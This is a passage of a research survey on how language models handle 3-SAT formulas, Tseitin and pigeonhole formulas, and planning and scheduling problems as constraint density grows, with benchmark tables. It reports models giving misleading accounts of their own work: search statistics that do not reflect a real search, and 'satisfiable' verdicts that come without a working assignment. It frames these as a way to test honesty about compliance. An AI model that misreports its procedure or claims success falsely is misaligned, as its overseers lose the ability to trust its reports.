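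R1's accuracy barely depended on the share of orders that worked. In its written reasoning, R1 tried values, worked out what they forced, and returned to earlier choices, much as a solver does, whereas GPT-4o made one choice after another without going back. R1 still sometimes stopped before it had tried every possibility, or treated a variable as set after undoing that choice. It also sometimes considered only 47 of 48 clauses, and overlooking one clause is enough to produce a false report of success.

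Hazra and colleagues also changed their conclusions after testing R1. The abstract of an earlier version of their paper, *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, described language models as "incapable of performing true reasoning", whereas the later version raised a possible step change in reasoning ability. R1 dates from January 2025 and the other models are older or about the same age, so the problem sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to current models.

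### Seventy-five variables

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models on much larger formulas, including GPT-5, o1, a DeepSeek reasoning model and several versions of Claude. They generated 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities (3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5). All of the formulas were satisfiable at the lowest density and almost none were at the highest, but most models kept answering "satisfiable" as density rose.

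GPT-5 was the only model that called fewer formulas satisfiable as density rose, but its decline started later and was much more gradual than the actual decline in satisfiable formulas. o1 answered "unsatisfiable" more often than most models, which made it more accurate at high densities but less accurate at a density of 3.5, where every formula had a solution.

The prompt also asked each model to describe its procedure by reporting how many times it had branched and how many conflicts it had met. A real solver's branch count peaked near the threshold, while most models' reported counts stayed low or moved erratically. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the reported counts didn't reflect an actual search and excluded them from the assessment.

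If a program ignores the formula and always answers "satisfiable", its score depends only on how many of the 320 formulas are satisfiable. The table gives this program's accuracy and its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its "satisfiable" answers that are right) with recall (the share of satisfiable formulas it identifies).

| Satisfiable formulas out of 320 | Accuracy | F1 score |
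|---|---|---|
| 320 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 288 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 160 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 32 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0% | Undefined |

Most models scored at or near 100% at a density of 3.5, but most fell towards zero at 5.0 and above. A program that never reads the formula produces the same curve, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the models' reasoning collapses as constraints increase.

A program could count the clauses and answer "satisfiable" below the threshold and "unsatisfiable" above it. It would be right nearly every time far from the threshold and about half the time near it. Verma points out that a model using density this way could appear to fail near the threshold without being sensitive to how hard any particular formula is to solve.

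### The bias towards "satisfiable"

Other experiments found the same bias, though its strength varies greatly between models. In Verma's tests, Llama 4 was right about every satisfiable random formula and wrong about every unsatisfiable one, even though the unsatisfiable ones had twice the density. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) tested five older open models on formulas from *SATBench*, a set of 2,100 logic puzzles built by Wei, Wu and colleagues. On unsatisfiable formulas, Llama3-70B answered "satisfiable" in 80% of its completions.

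The models' written reasoning suggests how this happens. On unsatisfiable formulas, they tended to propose an assignment and check it, which can't establish that no solution exists. Sourav and Balwani then told Llama3-70B to split the problem into cases, follow the forced consequences, look for contradictions, and claim a solution only after checking a complete assignment. Its accuracy rose from 13.3% to 85%.

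That gain could have come from better reasoning, but any prompt that makes a model answer "unsatisfiable" more often will raise its score on unsatisfiable formulas. To tell which caused the gain, a tester would have to use the same prompt on satisfiable formulas too.

Sourav and Balwani also compared wrong answers from Llama3-8B with right answers from Qwen3-14B on the same satisfiable formulas. The reasoning before the wrong answers was about half as long, and a larger share of its sentences involved checking. The two models mentioned similar proportions of the clauses. Signs of checking in a model's reasoning are therefore weak evidence that its answer is right, although the difference in checking did not appear when they compared Llama3-8B with a larger Llama model.

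In an honesty test, the bias can lead a model to make more false claims as density rises simply because more of the formulas are unsatisfiable.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Hazra and colleagues found that accuracy fell and then recovered as density rose, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly fell. Several differences between the experiments can explain the discrepancy.

The studies differ most obviously in the size of their formulas. Hazra and colleagues' largest had 110 clauses, and Zhang and colleagues' smallest had more than 260. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues collected 70 unsatisfiable formulas at each of 13 sizes, from 5 to 140 variables, keeping the density between 3.5 and 4.0. Models recognised a smaller share of them as the formulas grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables upwards. Both studies tested a DeepSeek reasoning model, possibly in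 different versions. R1 did far better than the other models on Hazra and colleagues' small menu problems. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the DeepSeek model's F1 score for detecting unsatisfiable formulas was around 0.5 at 75 variables, about the same as that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model.

*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* proves that the design of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, allows them to decide 3-SAT formulas up to a chosen size by writing out a backtracking search. When the researchers trained a transformer on examples of such searches, it worked on new formulas of the sizes it had seen in training but was unreliable on larger ones.

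The studies also graded different things. In the menu task, a model got credit for a satisfiable formula only if its order worked. Zhang and colleagues also asked for an assignment, but their accuracy figures count only the verdict. With 75 variables and a density of 3.5, only about one assignment in 1.7 × 10^15 is a solution, so a model has no realistic chance of guessing one, but it can still get full marks for the verdict by writing a single word.

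The balance of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas also changed with density in both studies, and each model's default answer determined whether that change helped or hurt its accuracy. Accuracy will recover at high density for a model that returns empty lists when menus are long, but not for one that keeps answering "satisfiable".

The studies agree that language models often have trouble recognising unsatisfiable formulas. When Hazra and colleagues ran a version of their task that asked only for a yes or no, every model except R1 had this trouble. The bias was therefore already present in small problems, and grading by overall accuracy partly hid it.

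### Matched pairs

To build their matched pairs, Zhang and colleagues edited each unsatisfiable formula from their second experiment until a solver confirmed that it was satisfiable. The edits were small, such as negating one alternative in a clause, swapping one variable for another or deleting a clause. A formula and its twin differ by at most one clause, so they can't be told apart by length or density.

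They then calculated the accurate differentiation rate, or ADR:

ADR = (pairs with both verdicts right) / (all pairs).

A program that gives the same answer every time has an ADR of 0. Tossing a coin for each formula gives an accuracy of 50% and an ADR of about 0.25.

The two verdicts' separate success rates limit what the ADR can be. If a model is right about a share s of the satisfiable formulas and a share u of the unsatisfiable ones, then

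max(0, s + u − 1) ≤ ADR ≤ min(s, u).

For example, a model that correctly classifies 90% of the satisfiable formulas and 40% of the unsatisfiable ones has an accuracy of 65%, but its ADR must lie between 0.3 and 0.4.

Models did well on very small formulas, but their performance fell quickly as the formulas grew. By 25 variables, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 50%, and the models without long reasoning typically had an ADR below 0.2. Tossing a coin would give a higher ADR, but a strong bias towards one answer lowers a model's ADR below that level even if the model extracts a little information from the formula.

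GPT-5 had an ADR of 0.79 at 25 variables and 0.35 at 50. The second figure is much less reliable because only about 20% of the runs at that size finished before timing out. If both runs finished for about a fifth of the 70 pairs, the figure is based on around 14 pairs, and each correct pair changes it by 7 percentage points. Counting the unfinished pairs as failures would reduce the ADR to about 0.07. But a model makes no false claim when its run times out, so a test of honesty should count timeouts separately from wrong answers.

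Matched pairs are also harder than ordinary random formulas. When editing one clause makes an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, any solution to the new formula must violate the original version of that clause, because it satisfies every other clause and would otherwise solve the original formula too. All three of the clause's original alternatives are false in every solution, which fixes the values of three variables. A typical satisfiable formula at a density of 3.5 leaves much more freedom. A low ADR shows that a model can't distinguish these close cases, but the model may still be able to solve looser formulas of the same size.

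The ADR doesn't require proof of either verdict. Zhang and colleagues report that it tends to be higher for models whose assignments work, but a model could in principle get both verdicts right without finding a solution. A stricter score would count the satisfiable twin as correct only if a checker confirmed the assignment. The unsatisfiable twin has no equally short evidence to check.

Zhang and colleagues also used these pairs to check whether models answered consistently when the problem took another form. They converted each formula into a vertex cover problem, which asks whether a limited number of points in a network can touch every link. Across all models, the answers for the network and the formula matched 75.3% of the time. A model that always says yes would match every time, so agreement alone doesn't show consistent reasoning. GPT-5's ADR at 25 variables dropped from 0.79 on formulas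 to about 0.27 on networks, close to the score from coin flips. The conversion may have made the problems harder partly by making them longer. In the textbook version, a formula with 25 variables and 95 clauses becomes a network of 335 points.

### Right verdicts with wrong assignments

2-SAT is easy for a solver at every density, so it helps separate failures of reasoning from the difficulty of search. Hazra and colleagues still found that most models' accuracy dipped near the 2-SAT threshold, though R1 was almost perfect throughout. On Zhang and colleagues' 2-SAT pairs, GPT-5 kept a high ADR up to the largest size, 50 variables, while Claude Opus 4 failed on almost every pair with more than 10 variables.

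Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, built 2-SAT formulas with known structures and tested seven open models on them. For each satisfiable formula, they graded the verdict and the assignment separately. In one family of formulas, a few variables are free, and every other variable must either match one of these or be its opposite. These formulas can be solved without search by choosing any values for the free variables and filling in the rest.

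The table shows results for four of the models on this family, with 60 prompts at each size.

| Model | Verdict right, 20 clauses | Assignment works, 20 clauses | Verdict right, 50 clauses | Assignment works, 50 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 50.0% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100% | 63.3% | 98.3% | 8.3% |
| QwQ 32B | 86.7% | 43.3% | 83.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.7% | 0% | 93.3% | 0% |

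With 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B correctly said in all 60 attempts that a solution existed, but it produced a working one in only 5. A grader who checked only the verdicts would have found no errors. An honesty test has to distinguish the claim that a formula is satisfiable from the claim that a given assignment satisfies it, because only a false claim about the assignment is a false compliance report.

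All the formulas in this family are satisfiable, so the verdict scores need to be compared with results on unsatisfiable formulas. Es-sebbani and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 answered "satisfiable" for 88.3% of the formulas in a family where none were, so its high verdict scores in the table mean very little. The rate was 26.4% for GPT-OSS-120B and 10.5% for Qwen3-Next. These two models distinguished between the families, even though they often couldn't produce a solution.

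The experiment also shows that accuracy can fall even when the share of assignments that work stays the same. With 20 clauses, formulas in this family have 10 dependent variables, and a random assignment has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. Adding free variables without adding clauses lowers the density and increases the number of solutions, but doesn't change that chance. Models did significantly worse on these looser formulas. Es-sebbani and colleagues explain that the models relied on merging variables that had to be equal, and with more free variables there were fewer to merge.

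Presentation also affected accuracy. Shuffling the clauses changed it in every family. Switching between fixed sentence patterns, such as rules about team membership or room lighting, had little effect, but accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points at comparable sizes when another language model rewrote each clause as a passage in a detective, spy or heist story. The logic was the same, but the models had to extract it from the prose first. Ordinary written instructions probably have some of the same effect, so a density that a model can handle with bare clauses may be too high for instructions in prose.

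### Newer models and access to solvers

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent results and covers a broader set of problems. It tested 12 models on 329 problems of 39 types, such as colouring networks, scheduling groups and placing queens on a chessboard. A model had to give a valid solution or correctly state that none existed. The set included only problems that at least one leading model had failed, so the scores don't measure general ability. The study also didn't vary density, but its results still show whether the gap between verdicts and solutions has persisted.

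| Model | Verdict right, no tools | Fully correct, no tools | Verdict right, with tools | Fully correct, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 66.9% | 94.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.2% | 51.7% | 86.3% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.8% | 42.6% | 90.9% | 77.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 72.0% | 18.5% | 91.8% | 70.5% |

Because 69.3% of the problems had solutions, always answering "satisfiable" would have given more correct verdicts than eight of the twelve models did without tools. Unfinished or unusable answers may explain some of those low scores.

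Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which ran without extended reasoning, shows the old bias towards calling problems satisfiable. Counts calculated from the reported percentages suggest that it correctly labelled about 220 of the 228 satisfiable problems but found a valid solution for only about 44. It identified about 17 of the 101 problems with no solution. GPT-5.5 had a much smaller gap between correct verdicts and valid solutions.

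In the tool condition, models could run Python code and use general-purpose solvers for up to eight rounds. Pati and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by 28 percentage points on average, and that cutting the limit to four rounds could lower it by as much as 37 points. The remaining errors show that a model with a solver can still fail if it translates the problem incorrectly, or doesn't run the solver and submit the result before its rounds run out.

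Random 3-SAT problems are simple to translate for a solver. Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo convert menus into formulas, then passed the formulas to the solver MiniSAT. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% at every density, so the dip near the threshold disappeared, even with a model that is now several generations old. If a model can run code, raising the density of a 3-SAT formula with a hundred variables will hardly ever make it fail. To get failures from such formulas, a tester has to withhold code execution and solvers, and the results then apply only to models working without them.

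Nobody appears to have published a comparable test across densities for the flagship models released in the second half of 2026. These models may well solve formulas that GPT-5 could not, so a tester would first have to find the formula size at which a current model begins to fail. Reusing the 75 variables from Zhang and colleagues' experiment could produce too few failures to study.

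## Whether problems hard for solvers are hard for models

A model's accuracy may fall near the satisfiability threshold because problems there require more search, but other properties of the formulas also change with density. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 75 variables, raising the density from 3.5 to 5.5 lengthened the formulas from about 260 clauses to about 410. The expected share of assignments that satisfy a formula fell by a factor of about 500 million, and solver effort and the mix of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas also changed. We can't tell from a curve of accuracy against density which of these changes caused a model's failures.

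Models do worse on longer problems even when the added length makes almost no extra work for a solver. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on their puzzles fell towards 50%, or chance, as the number of clauses approached 30. Es-sebbani and colleagues padded their 2-SAT formulas with clauses about new variables, which were easy to satisfy and had no bearing on the rest. A solver can handle such clauses with almost no effort, but models found working assignments less often on all three satisfiable families tested. The researchers also doubled a 50-clause formula by adding a copy with the variables renamed. Models did about as badly on the result as on 100 distinct clauses, and they rarely mentioned the repetition in their written reasoning.

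Even a dip in the middle of the density range is weak evidence of solver-like difficulty. One of Es-sebbani and colleagues' formula families links two groups of clauses with a single clause. These formulas always have a solution, which a 2-SAT solver finds quickly. As the number of variables changed with the number of clauses fixed at 75, accuracy dipped at intermediate numbers of variables, and some of the larger models recovered beyond that range. The curve resembled an easy-hard-easy pattern, although these formulas have no satisfiability threshold.

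Some researchers have graded problems for models by solver effort anyway. *ZebraLogic* (2025), a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, counts how often the solver Z3 runs into a contradiction and has to backtrack, averaged over 32 runs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATURN*, argue that the theory of phase transitions describes heuristic solvers and suits step-by-step reasoning poorly. For n variables and m clauses of k alternatives each, they estimate difficulty as

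log2 n + 2 log2 m − k + n/k.

Adding clauses always raises this estimate, so it has no peak. The estimate accounted for 71% and 72% of the variation in two models' average success rates. But Liu and colleagues used only satisfiable formulas, which also tend to get harder for solvers as density rises. The good fit therefore doesn't show that the models differ from solvers.

### Hard and easy formulas at nearly the same density

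To separate density from solver effort, a tester needs formulas that have the same density but take different amounts of effort to solve. Verma built them using known results about resolution proofs, which combine clauses two at a time until they produce a contradiction. When a modern solver hits a conflict, meaning a clause that its current choices make impossible to satisfy, it derives a new clause that prevents the same mistake. Each new clause can also be derived by resolution steps, so if every resolution proof of a formula is long, the solver has to go through many conflicts.

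Pigeonhole formulas are the classic example. With four pigeons and three holes, there are 12 variables, one for each pigeon in each hole. Four clauses require every pigeon to have a hole, and 18 forbid two pigeons from sharing one. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) explains that the contradiction is about counting, which is awkward to express in clauses. A proof has to reduce the problem from n holes to n − 1, then n − 2, and so on, which at some point requires extremely long clauses.

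Tseitin formulas replace counting with parity, or whether a number is odd or even. Suppose corridors join the rooms of a building, and each corridor has a light. For each room, the formula specifies whether the number of lit corridors at its doors must be odd or even. Every lit corridor has two ends, so the total over all rooms is always even. If an odd number of rooms must have an odd count, the total would have to be odd, so no setting of the lights can work.

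Three rooms in a triangle are enough to see this. Let room A demand an odd number and rooms B and C even numbers. B's two corridors must then match, and so must C's. All three corridors therefore match, which leaves A with either no lit corridors or two. No single demand is at fault, and as *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) points out, whether a Tseitin formula has a solution depends on the whole graph. (A graph is a set of points, or vertices, joined by edges. Here the vertices are rooms and the edges are corridors.)

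The shape of the graph determines how hard the contradiction is to prove. In a ladder, the rooms form two parallel rows, with a corridor across at every step. Adding the demands of the two rooms at one end cancels the corridor between them and leaves a condition on the two corridors leading onwards. If we keep adding one room at a time, the condition never involves more than three corridors. A parity condition on three variables takes four clauses to write, so the proof grows only in proportion to the length of the ladder.

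An expander is a graph without bottlenecks. Any group of up to half its rooms has many corridors leading out, roughly in proportion to the group's size. Halfway through the addition, the running condition therefore involves many variables and takes a very large number of clauses to write. A condition on 10 variables takes 512 clauses, and one on 20 takes 524,288. *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) cites a theorem that every resolution proof for such an expander is exponentially long, including proofs that don't use this addition. A square grid falls in between. According to *On bounded depth proofs for Tseitin formulas on the grid; revisited* (2022), a grid n rooms wide never needs a condition on more than about n variables, so the length of its proof is at most exponential in n, even though the grid has n² rooms.

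As with XOR-SAT, all these formulas are easy for a program that adds the parity equations directly. A language model that recognised the pattern could just count the rooms that need an odd number.

If every room has three corridors, V rooms give 1.5V variables and 4V clauses, a density of 2.67. A ladder has slightly fewer corridors and clauses because its four corner rooms have only two corridors each. At the sizes Verma used to test models, ladders have a density of about 2.4 to 2.5, close to the expanders' 2.67.

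### What the solver and the models found hard

Verma first confirmed that expander formulas are harder than ladder formulas for the solver Glucose. They caused 3.3 times as many conflicts on average at about 12 variables, and 51 times as many at about 60. Five other solvers gave the same ordering on the larger formulas.

Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 each received 243 formulas as lists of numbered variables and had to say whether each formula was satisfiable. There were 60 formulas in each of four families, plus three pigeonhole formulas. Answers without a verdict counted as wrong. The table shows the typical number of solver conflicts at about 24 variables, except in the pigeonhole row, which covers 12 to 30 variables.

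| Family | Density | Solver conflicts | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable | 3 | 2.5 | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Tseitin, expander | 2.67 | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Tseitin, ladder | 2.4–2.5 | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 6 | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Pigeonhole | 1.8–2.7 | 7–157 | 100% | 33% | 100% |

Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 did better on the ladders than on the expanders, by 20 and 17 percentage points, matching the solver's order of difficulty. Llama 4 did 32 points worse on the ladders. Across all three models, scores were 1.7 points higher on the ladders. If the two families were equally hard, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in four (p = 0.74).

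The pooled figure averages large effects in opposite directions, so it doesn't show that the graph's shape made no difference. The gaps for the two Llama models are both larger than chance would easily produce. But the results contradict the idea that the solver's ordering applies to models in general. Verma had required a gap of at least 20 points in two of the three models, and that models be wrong more often as solver conflicts increased. Neither condition held. Across the unsatisfiable formulas, correctness rose slightly with solver effort (a correlation of +0.15), as it did for each model separately.

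The dense random formulas show the mismatch more clearly. Glucose needed only about 11 conflicts to refute a 24-variable formula of this kind, but Llama 4 got none of the 60 right and Mistral Large 3 got only one right. Length may have contributed, since each of these formulas has 144 clauses, compared with 64 for an expander formula with the same number of variables. The models' bias towards answering "satisfiable" also lowers accuracy on every unsatisfiable family.

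### The same formulas with different names

Renaming a formula's variables or reordering its clauses does not change its logic. *LGMT* (2026), a method for testing models' reasoning, builds on the principle that a sound reasoner should give the same answer after such a change. These changes also do not affect the length of the shortest resolution proof, so they are a good way to isolate the effect of a formula's appearance.

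Verma took five pigeonhole formulas, with three to seven holes, and made 15 scrambled versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and the literals within them. Llama 3.3 was right about all five originals but only 6.7% of the scrambled versions, and its accuracy fell by at least 87 percentage points for every formula. Llama 4 was wrong about all the originals and nearly all the scrambled versions, so scrambling could hardly have lowered its score.

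The 100% for Llama 3.3 in the pigeonhole row of the table is therefore weak evidence of its ability to reason about pigeonholes. The model may have met the standard layout in training. Verma doesn't go as far as that explanation, because in a related test satisfiable lookalikes misled Llama 3.3 only some of the time and Llama 4 hardly at all. The experiment also has only five independent formulas, since the 15 versions of each are variations on one problem. Even a fall in all five gives p = 0.0625 on a two-sided sign test.

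### Writing more on harder problems

A model that can't solve a hard problem might still respond to its difficulty by writing more before answering. Verma looked for this by counting tokens, the pieces of text that models produce. Llama 3.3 wrote a median of 555 tokens for expanders and 557 for ladders. Llama 4 wrote less for expanders than for ladders, and Mistral Large 3 showed no clear difference.

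Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with extended reasoning, wrote far more but didn't follow the solver's ordering consistently either. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, its median length was 8,385 tokens for expanders and 9,998 for ladders. On larger formulas with twice the limit, the median was higher for expanders (19,976) than for ladders (17,889), though chance could explain the difference (p = 0.17). These figures exclude answers that reached the limit, so they omit some of the longest attempts.

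Nemotron had the most trouble with the dense random formulas that Glucose refuted most easily. Under the lower token limit, all 28 of its answers to these formulas reached the limit, and only 3.6% were right. The length of a model's reasoning therefore can't replace a direct measurement of its accuracy. These results also don't show that Nemotron used its effort badly, since extra tokens are best used on problems where they improve the answer, and those aren't necessarily the hardest problems for a solver.

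### How far Verma's result reaches

The 51-fold difference in solver effort comes from formulas with about 60 variables, whereas Verma measured accuracy on formulas with 12 to 30, where the models could still get a reasonable share right. At 24 variables, the expander formulas caused only about 3.4 times as many conflicts as the ladders, and a hundred or so conflicts is trivial work for a solver. A difference that small might not affect how often the models fail, even if a 50-fold difference would. The second Nemotron run used larger formulas, with up to 11,579 conflicts, but it measured the length of only 24 answers per family.

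The models also gave only verdicts, and every Tseitin formula in the comparison was unsatisfiable, so a model's accuracy on a family was the share of formulas it called unsatisfiable. Llama 4 could have called more of the expander formulas unsatisfiable because of how they looked, without attempting a proof.

Matched pairs would help here, because changing one room's demand from odd to even makes a Tseitin formula on a connected graph satisfiable without altering its density or length. In the satisfiable versions, exactly the same share of assignments works for an expander and a ladder with the same number of rooms (1 in 32,768 for 16 rooms). Hazra and colleagues found that this share is closely linked to most models' accuracy, so keeping it equal removes another possible explanation for a difference in accuracy between the two graphs.

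The three models in the accuracy test answer without extended reasoning, and none is close to the strongest models of late 2026. A fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, gave no verdict on 189 of the 243 formulas, so Verma left it out of the main results. More capable models might follow the solver's order of difficulty more closely if they search more systematically, or less closely if they recognise the parity argument.

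Tseitin and pigeonhole formulas are highly structured, but the proposed test would use random ones. To check whether random formulas that are hard for solvers are also hard for models, a tester could generate thousands of unsatisfiable ones with the same numbers of variables and clauses, so that density stays fixed. The tester could then compare a model's accuracy on the formulas that took a solver the most effort and those that took the least. Satisfiable formulas need a separate comparison because the theory of proof length doesn't apply to them.

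### Evidence that proof difficulty matters

Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposed using proof difficulty to understand why models fail on unsatisfiable formulas. They compared Tseitin formulas on different graphs with equal numbers of clauses and found that some families were still substantially harder than others. They also found that models often had a strong bias towards one verdict that was not visible in their overall accuracy.

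Like Verma, Jiang and Cai found that the number of clauses doesn't determine a model's accuracy, and that Tseitin formulas on different graphs can produce very different scores. They disagree about whether proof difficulty explains the differences. Jiang and Cai matched only the number of clauses, so the number of variables, prompt length and clause length could still vary between families, as Verma notes. Verma controlled these more tightly and found that the order of difficulty depended on the model. Jiang and Cai describe their study as preliminary and left the comparison with solver effort on individual formulas to future work.

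A larger study of newer models gives more support to proof difficulty as a predictor of which problems are hard for models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) asked 24 models for full proofs of 300 problems from eight families. Each step could draw on at most five earlier statements, and a solver checked that it followed from them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 72% of the problems, GPT-5.2 solved 53% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 44%.

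The leading models did well on chains of implications and fairly well on graph colouring. They did much worse on Tseitin formulas, a variant of the pigeonhole problem, and two families with hidden counting contradictions. No model reached 40% on one of the counting families, in which some constraints require at least half of certain variables to be true and others allow at most half. Some of the easier families had larger problems, so size doesn't explain the ranking.

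These hard families are also known for requiring long resolution proofs. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou kept only problems with a resolution proof of fewer than 300 steps, so enormous proofs don't explain the models' failures. The researchers suggest that models and resolution both work well with small groups of statements but struggle when a contradiction appears only after combining nearly all of them. The mistakes were often elementary. In one proof, GPT-5.2 concluded from "A16 or A15" that A15 was true. When the researchers showed nine leading models a faulty step from each of their own logically flawed proofs, the models rejected every one. The models had trouble completing a long argument without a mistake, even when each inference was easy.

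Models can also avoid a solver's difficulties by recognising the problem. In more than a dozen of the 70 colouring problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that the abstract formulas described a graph. In one, it found four points that were all linked to one another and so couldn't be coloured with three colours.

The tasks may partly explain the conflict with Verma, because a model can guess a verdict but not a proof. Solver difficulty could matter more when a model has to produce the work itself. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou didn't match their families for density, so their ranking can't settle the question either.

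### Calibrating density for each model

Density is still useful for building a test because it affects a random formula's length and expected number of solutions in the same way regardless of which model is tested. A tester can therefore order problems by density and know how these two properties change, but can't assume that each increase in density makes the problems harder for a particular model, or that the same density is equally hard for two models.

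The tester first has to measure how hard the formulas are for each model. A pilot run would give each model formulas at several densities and record how often its answers pass the checker, separately for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Each formula should appear in several scrambled versions, with the average counted as one result, so that a formula doesn't seem easy just because its layout is familiar to the model. If one model fails half the time at a density of 3 and another does so at a density of 4, the tester can compare their compliance reports at those densities, where their failure rates are equal. Comparing them at the same density would mix differences in honesty with differences in ability.

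## Planning and scheduling under growing constraints

Order matters in a planning problem because each action changes which actions are possible next, whereas solving a satisfiability problem means finding values that fit together, in any order. In Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs, a robot arm moves one block at a time. Suppose a red block is on top of a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the goal is to have the blue block on top of the red one. The arm has to lift the red block, put it on the table, pick up the blue block and stack it on the red one.

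A planning problem describes the situation with yes-or-no state variables, such as whether the red block is on the table. It gives their initial values, the values required at the end (the goal), and the available actions, called operators. Each operator has preconditions, which must hold before it can be used, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of operators that reaches the goal without violating a precondition. A checker can test a plan by simulating it one step at a time.

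### Operators per variable

In random planning problems, the ratio of operators to state variables is the counterpart of density, but it has the opposite effect, because an extra operator can only make new plans possible, whereas an extra clause in a 3-SAT formula can only rule out solutions. Bylander found in 1996 that raising this ratio takes random problems from almost never having a plan to almost always having one. Problems far from this transition were easy. With few operators, a program could usually prove that no plan existed by finding a goal that no operator achieved. With many, it could reach the goal by repeatedly taking whichever step looked best.

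Rintanen (2004), in *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning*, studied the harder problems in between and found that the switch in Bylander's model doesn't settle at a fixed ratio. Each operator in Rintanen's experiments has two effects, and the goal is to reverse the initial value of every variable. With n variables, a random operator achieves any particular part of the goal with probability 1/n. If there are c operators per variable, the probability that none of them achieves it is

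(1 − 1/n)^(cn) ≈ e^(−c).

The expected number of unachievable parts is therefore about n × e^(−c). With five operators per variable, this is about 0.1 for 20 variables but about 7 for 1,000. The ratio of operators to variables needed to avoid such trivial failures grows with the logarithm of n, whereas the 3-SAT threshold stays near 4.27 regardless of formula size.

Rintanen avoided these failures by making every variable appear equally often in the operators' effects. With 20 variables, practically all of the new problems had a plan soon after the ratio passed six. Among the problems that had a plan, the hardest were at a ratio of about two, well away from the point where half of all problems were solvable. In 3-SAT the hardest problems are at that halfway point, so a tester who expected the same here would look for them at the wrong ratio.

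The ratio also affects plan length. Rintanen's problems needed the longest plans where operators were scarcest, and language models do worse on longer plans. In *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), which tests planning on grids with obstacles, success fell to 50% at 23 to 25 actions for the Claude models and at 9 for GPT-5.4. Density also mattered. With the same number of obstacles, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 48.3% of the problems on one size of grid and 80.0% on a larger one, where the obstacles were more spread out but routes were not proportionally longer.

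### Plans of unknown length

The analogy with satisfiability weakens when nothing limits the length of a plan. A solution to a 3-SAT formula has one value for each variable, but a short planning problem can require an enormous plan. For example, an odometer with 20 binary wheels that only counts upwards can be described with 20 operators, one for turning each wheel from 0 to 1. Getting from all zeros to all ones takes 1,048,575 steps.

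Bylander (1994) proved that planning is PSPACE-complete even when every operator has only two preconditions and two effects, so it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Unlike a solution to a 3-SAT formula, a plan may be far too long to write down and check.

Proving that no plan exists is also harder. Some planners encode whether a plan with h steps exists as a satisfiability formula and give it to a solver. If there is no such plan, they try a larger h, but this rules out only the lengths tried so far. For problems with 20 variables, Rintanen could determine whether a plan existed by using a program that explored every reachable state. This took too long for problems with 40 or 60 variables, so Rintanen counted a problem as unsolvable if the planner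 found no plan within ten minutes or a set plan length. Rintanen warned that some of these problems might have plans.

Fixing the length of the plan restores much of the analogy. In *Parametrized Families of Hard Planning Problems from Phase Transitions* (2014), Rieffel, Venturelli and colleagues generated planning problems from the two network problems that Cheeseman and colleagues had studied. In the navigation version, a rover must visit each site exactly once. In the scheduling version, each task gets one of three time slots, and conflicting tasks can't share a slot. Every plan has exactly one action per site or task. Both versions switched sharply between solvable and unsolvable, and planners were slowest near the switch.

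Adding links makes a plan more likely to exist in navigation, where a link is a route the rover can take, but less likely in scheduling, where a link is a conflict. For 40 sites, the formula that Rieffel and colleagues used puts the navigation threshold at about five routes per site. They generated scheduling problems with about 4.5 conflicts per task. A tester who wants planning problems near a known threshold can use either family, but must specify whether "denser" means more routes or more conflicts.

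### Up to 200 precedence constraints

*R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) tested nine models on project schedules by adding constraints one at a time. Each project has tasks with fixed durations, resources with limited capacity, and precedence constraints, such as installing a server before testing it. The number of precedence constraints ranges from 1 to 200, with ten problems at each level, and none is implied by the others.

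The simplest problems have only precedence constraints. A harder synthetic set adds periods when resources are unavailable, earliest start times and deadlines, and pairs of tasks that can't overlap. Each type has a 75% chance of being applied. Another set, generated the same way, describes moving servers to a new data centre. The models had to produce a complete schedule in one attempt without tools.

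The table shows each model's breakpoint, the lowest number of precedence constraints at which it solved fewer than 70% of the problems. The precedence-only column is for projects with five layers of tasks.

| Model | Precedence only | All constraint types | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Above 200 | Above 200 | 95 |
| o3 | Above 200 | Above 200 | 49 |
| Grok 4 | Above 200 | 40 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 199 | 50 | 50 |
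| o4-mini | 100 | 25 | 16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 39 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen3 | 22 | 6 | 4 |
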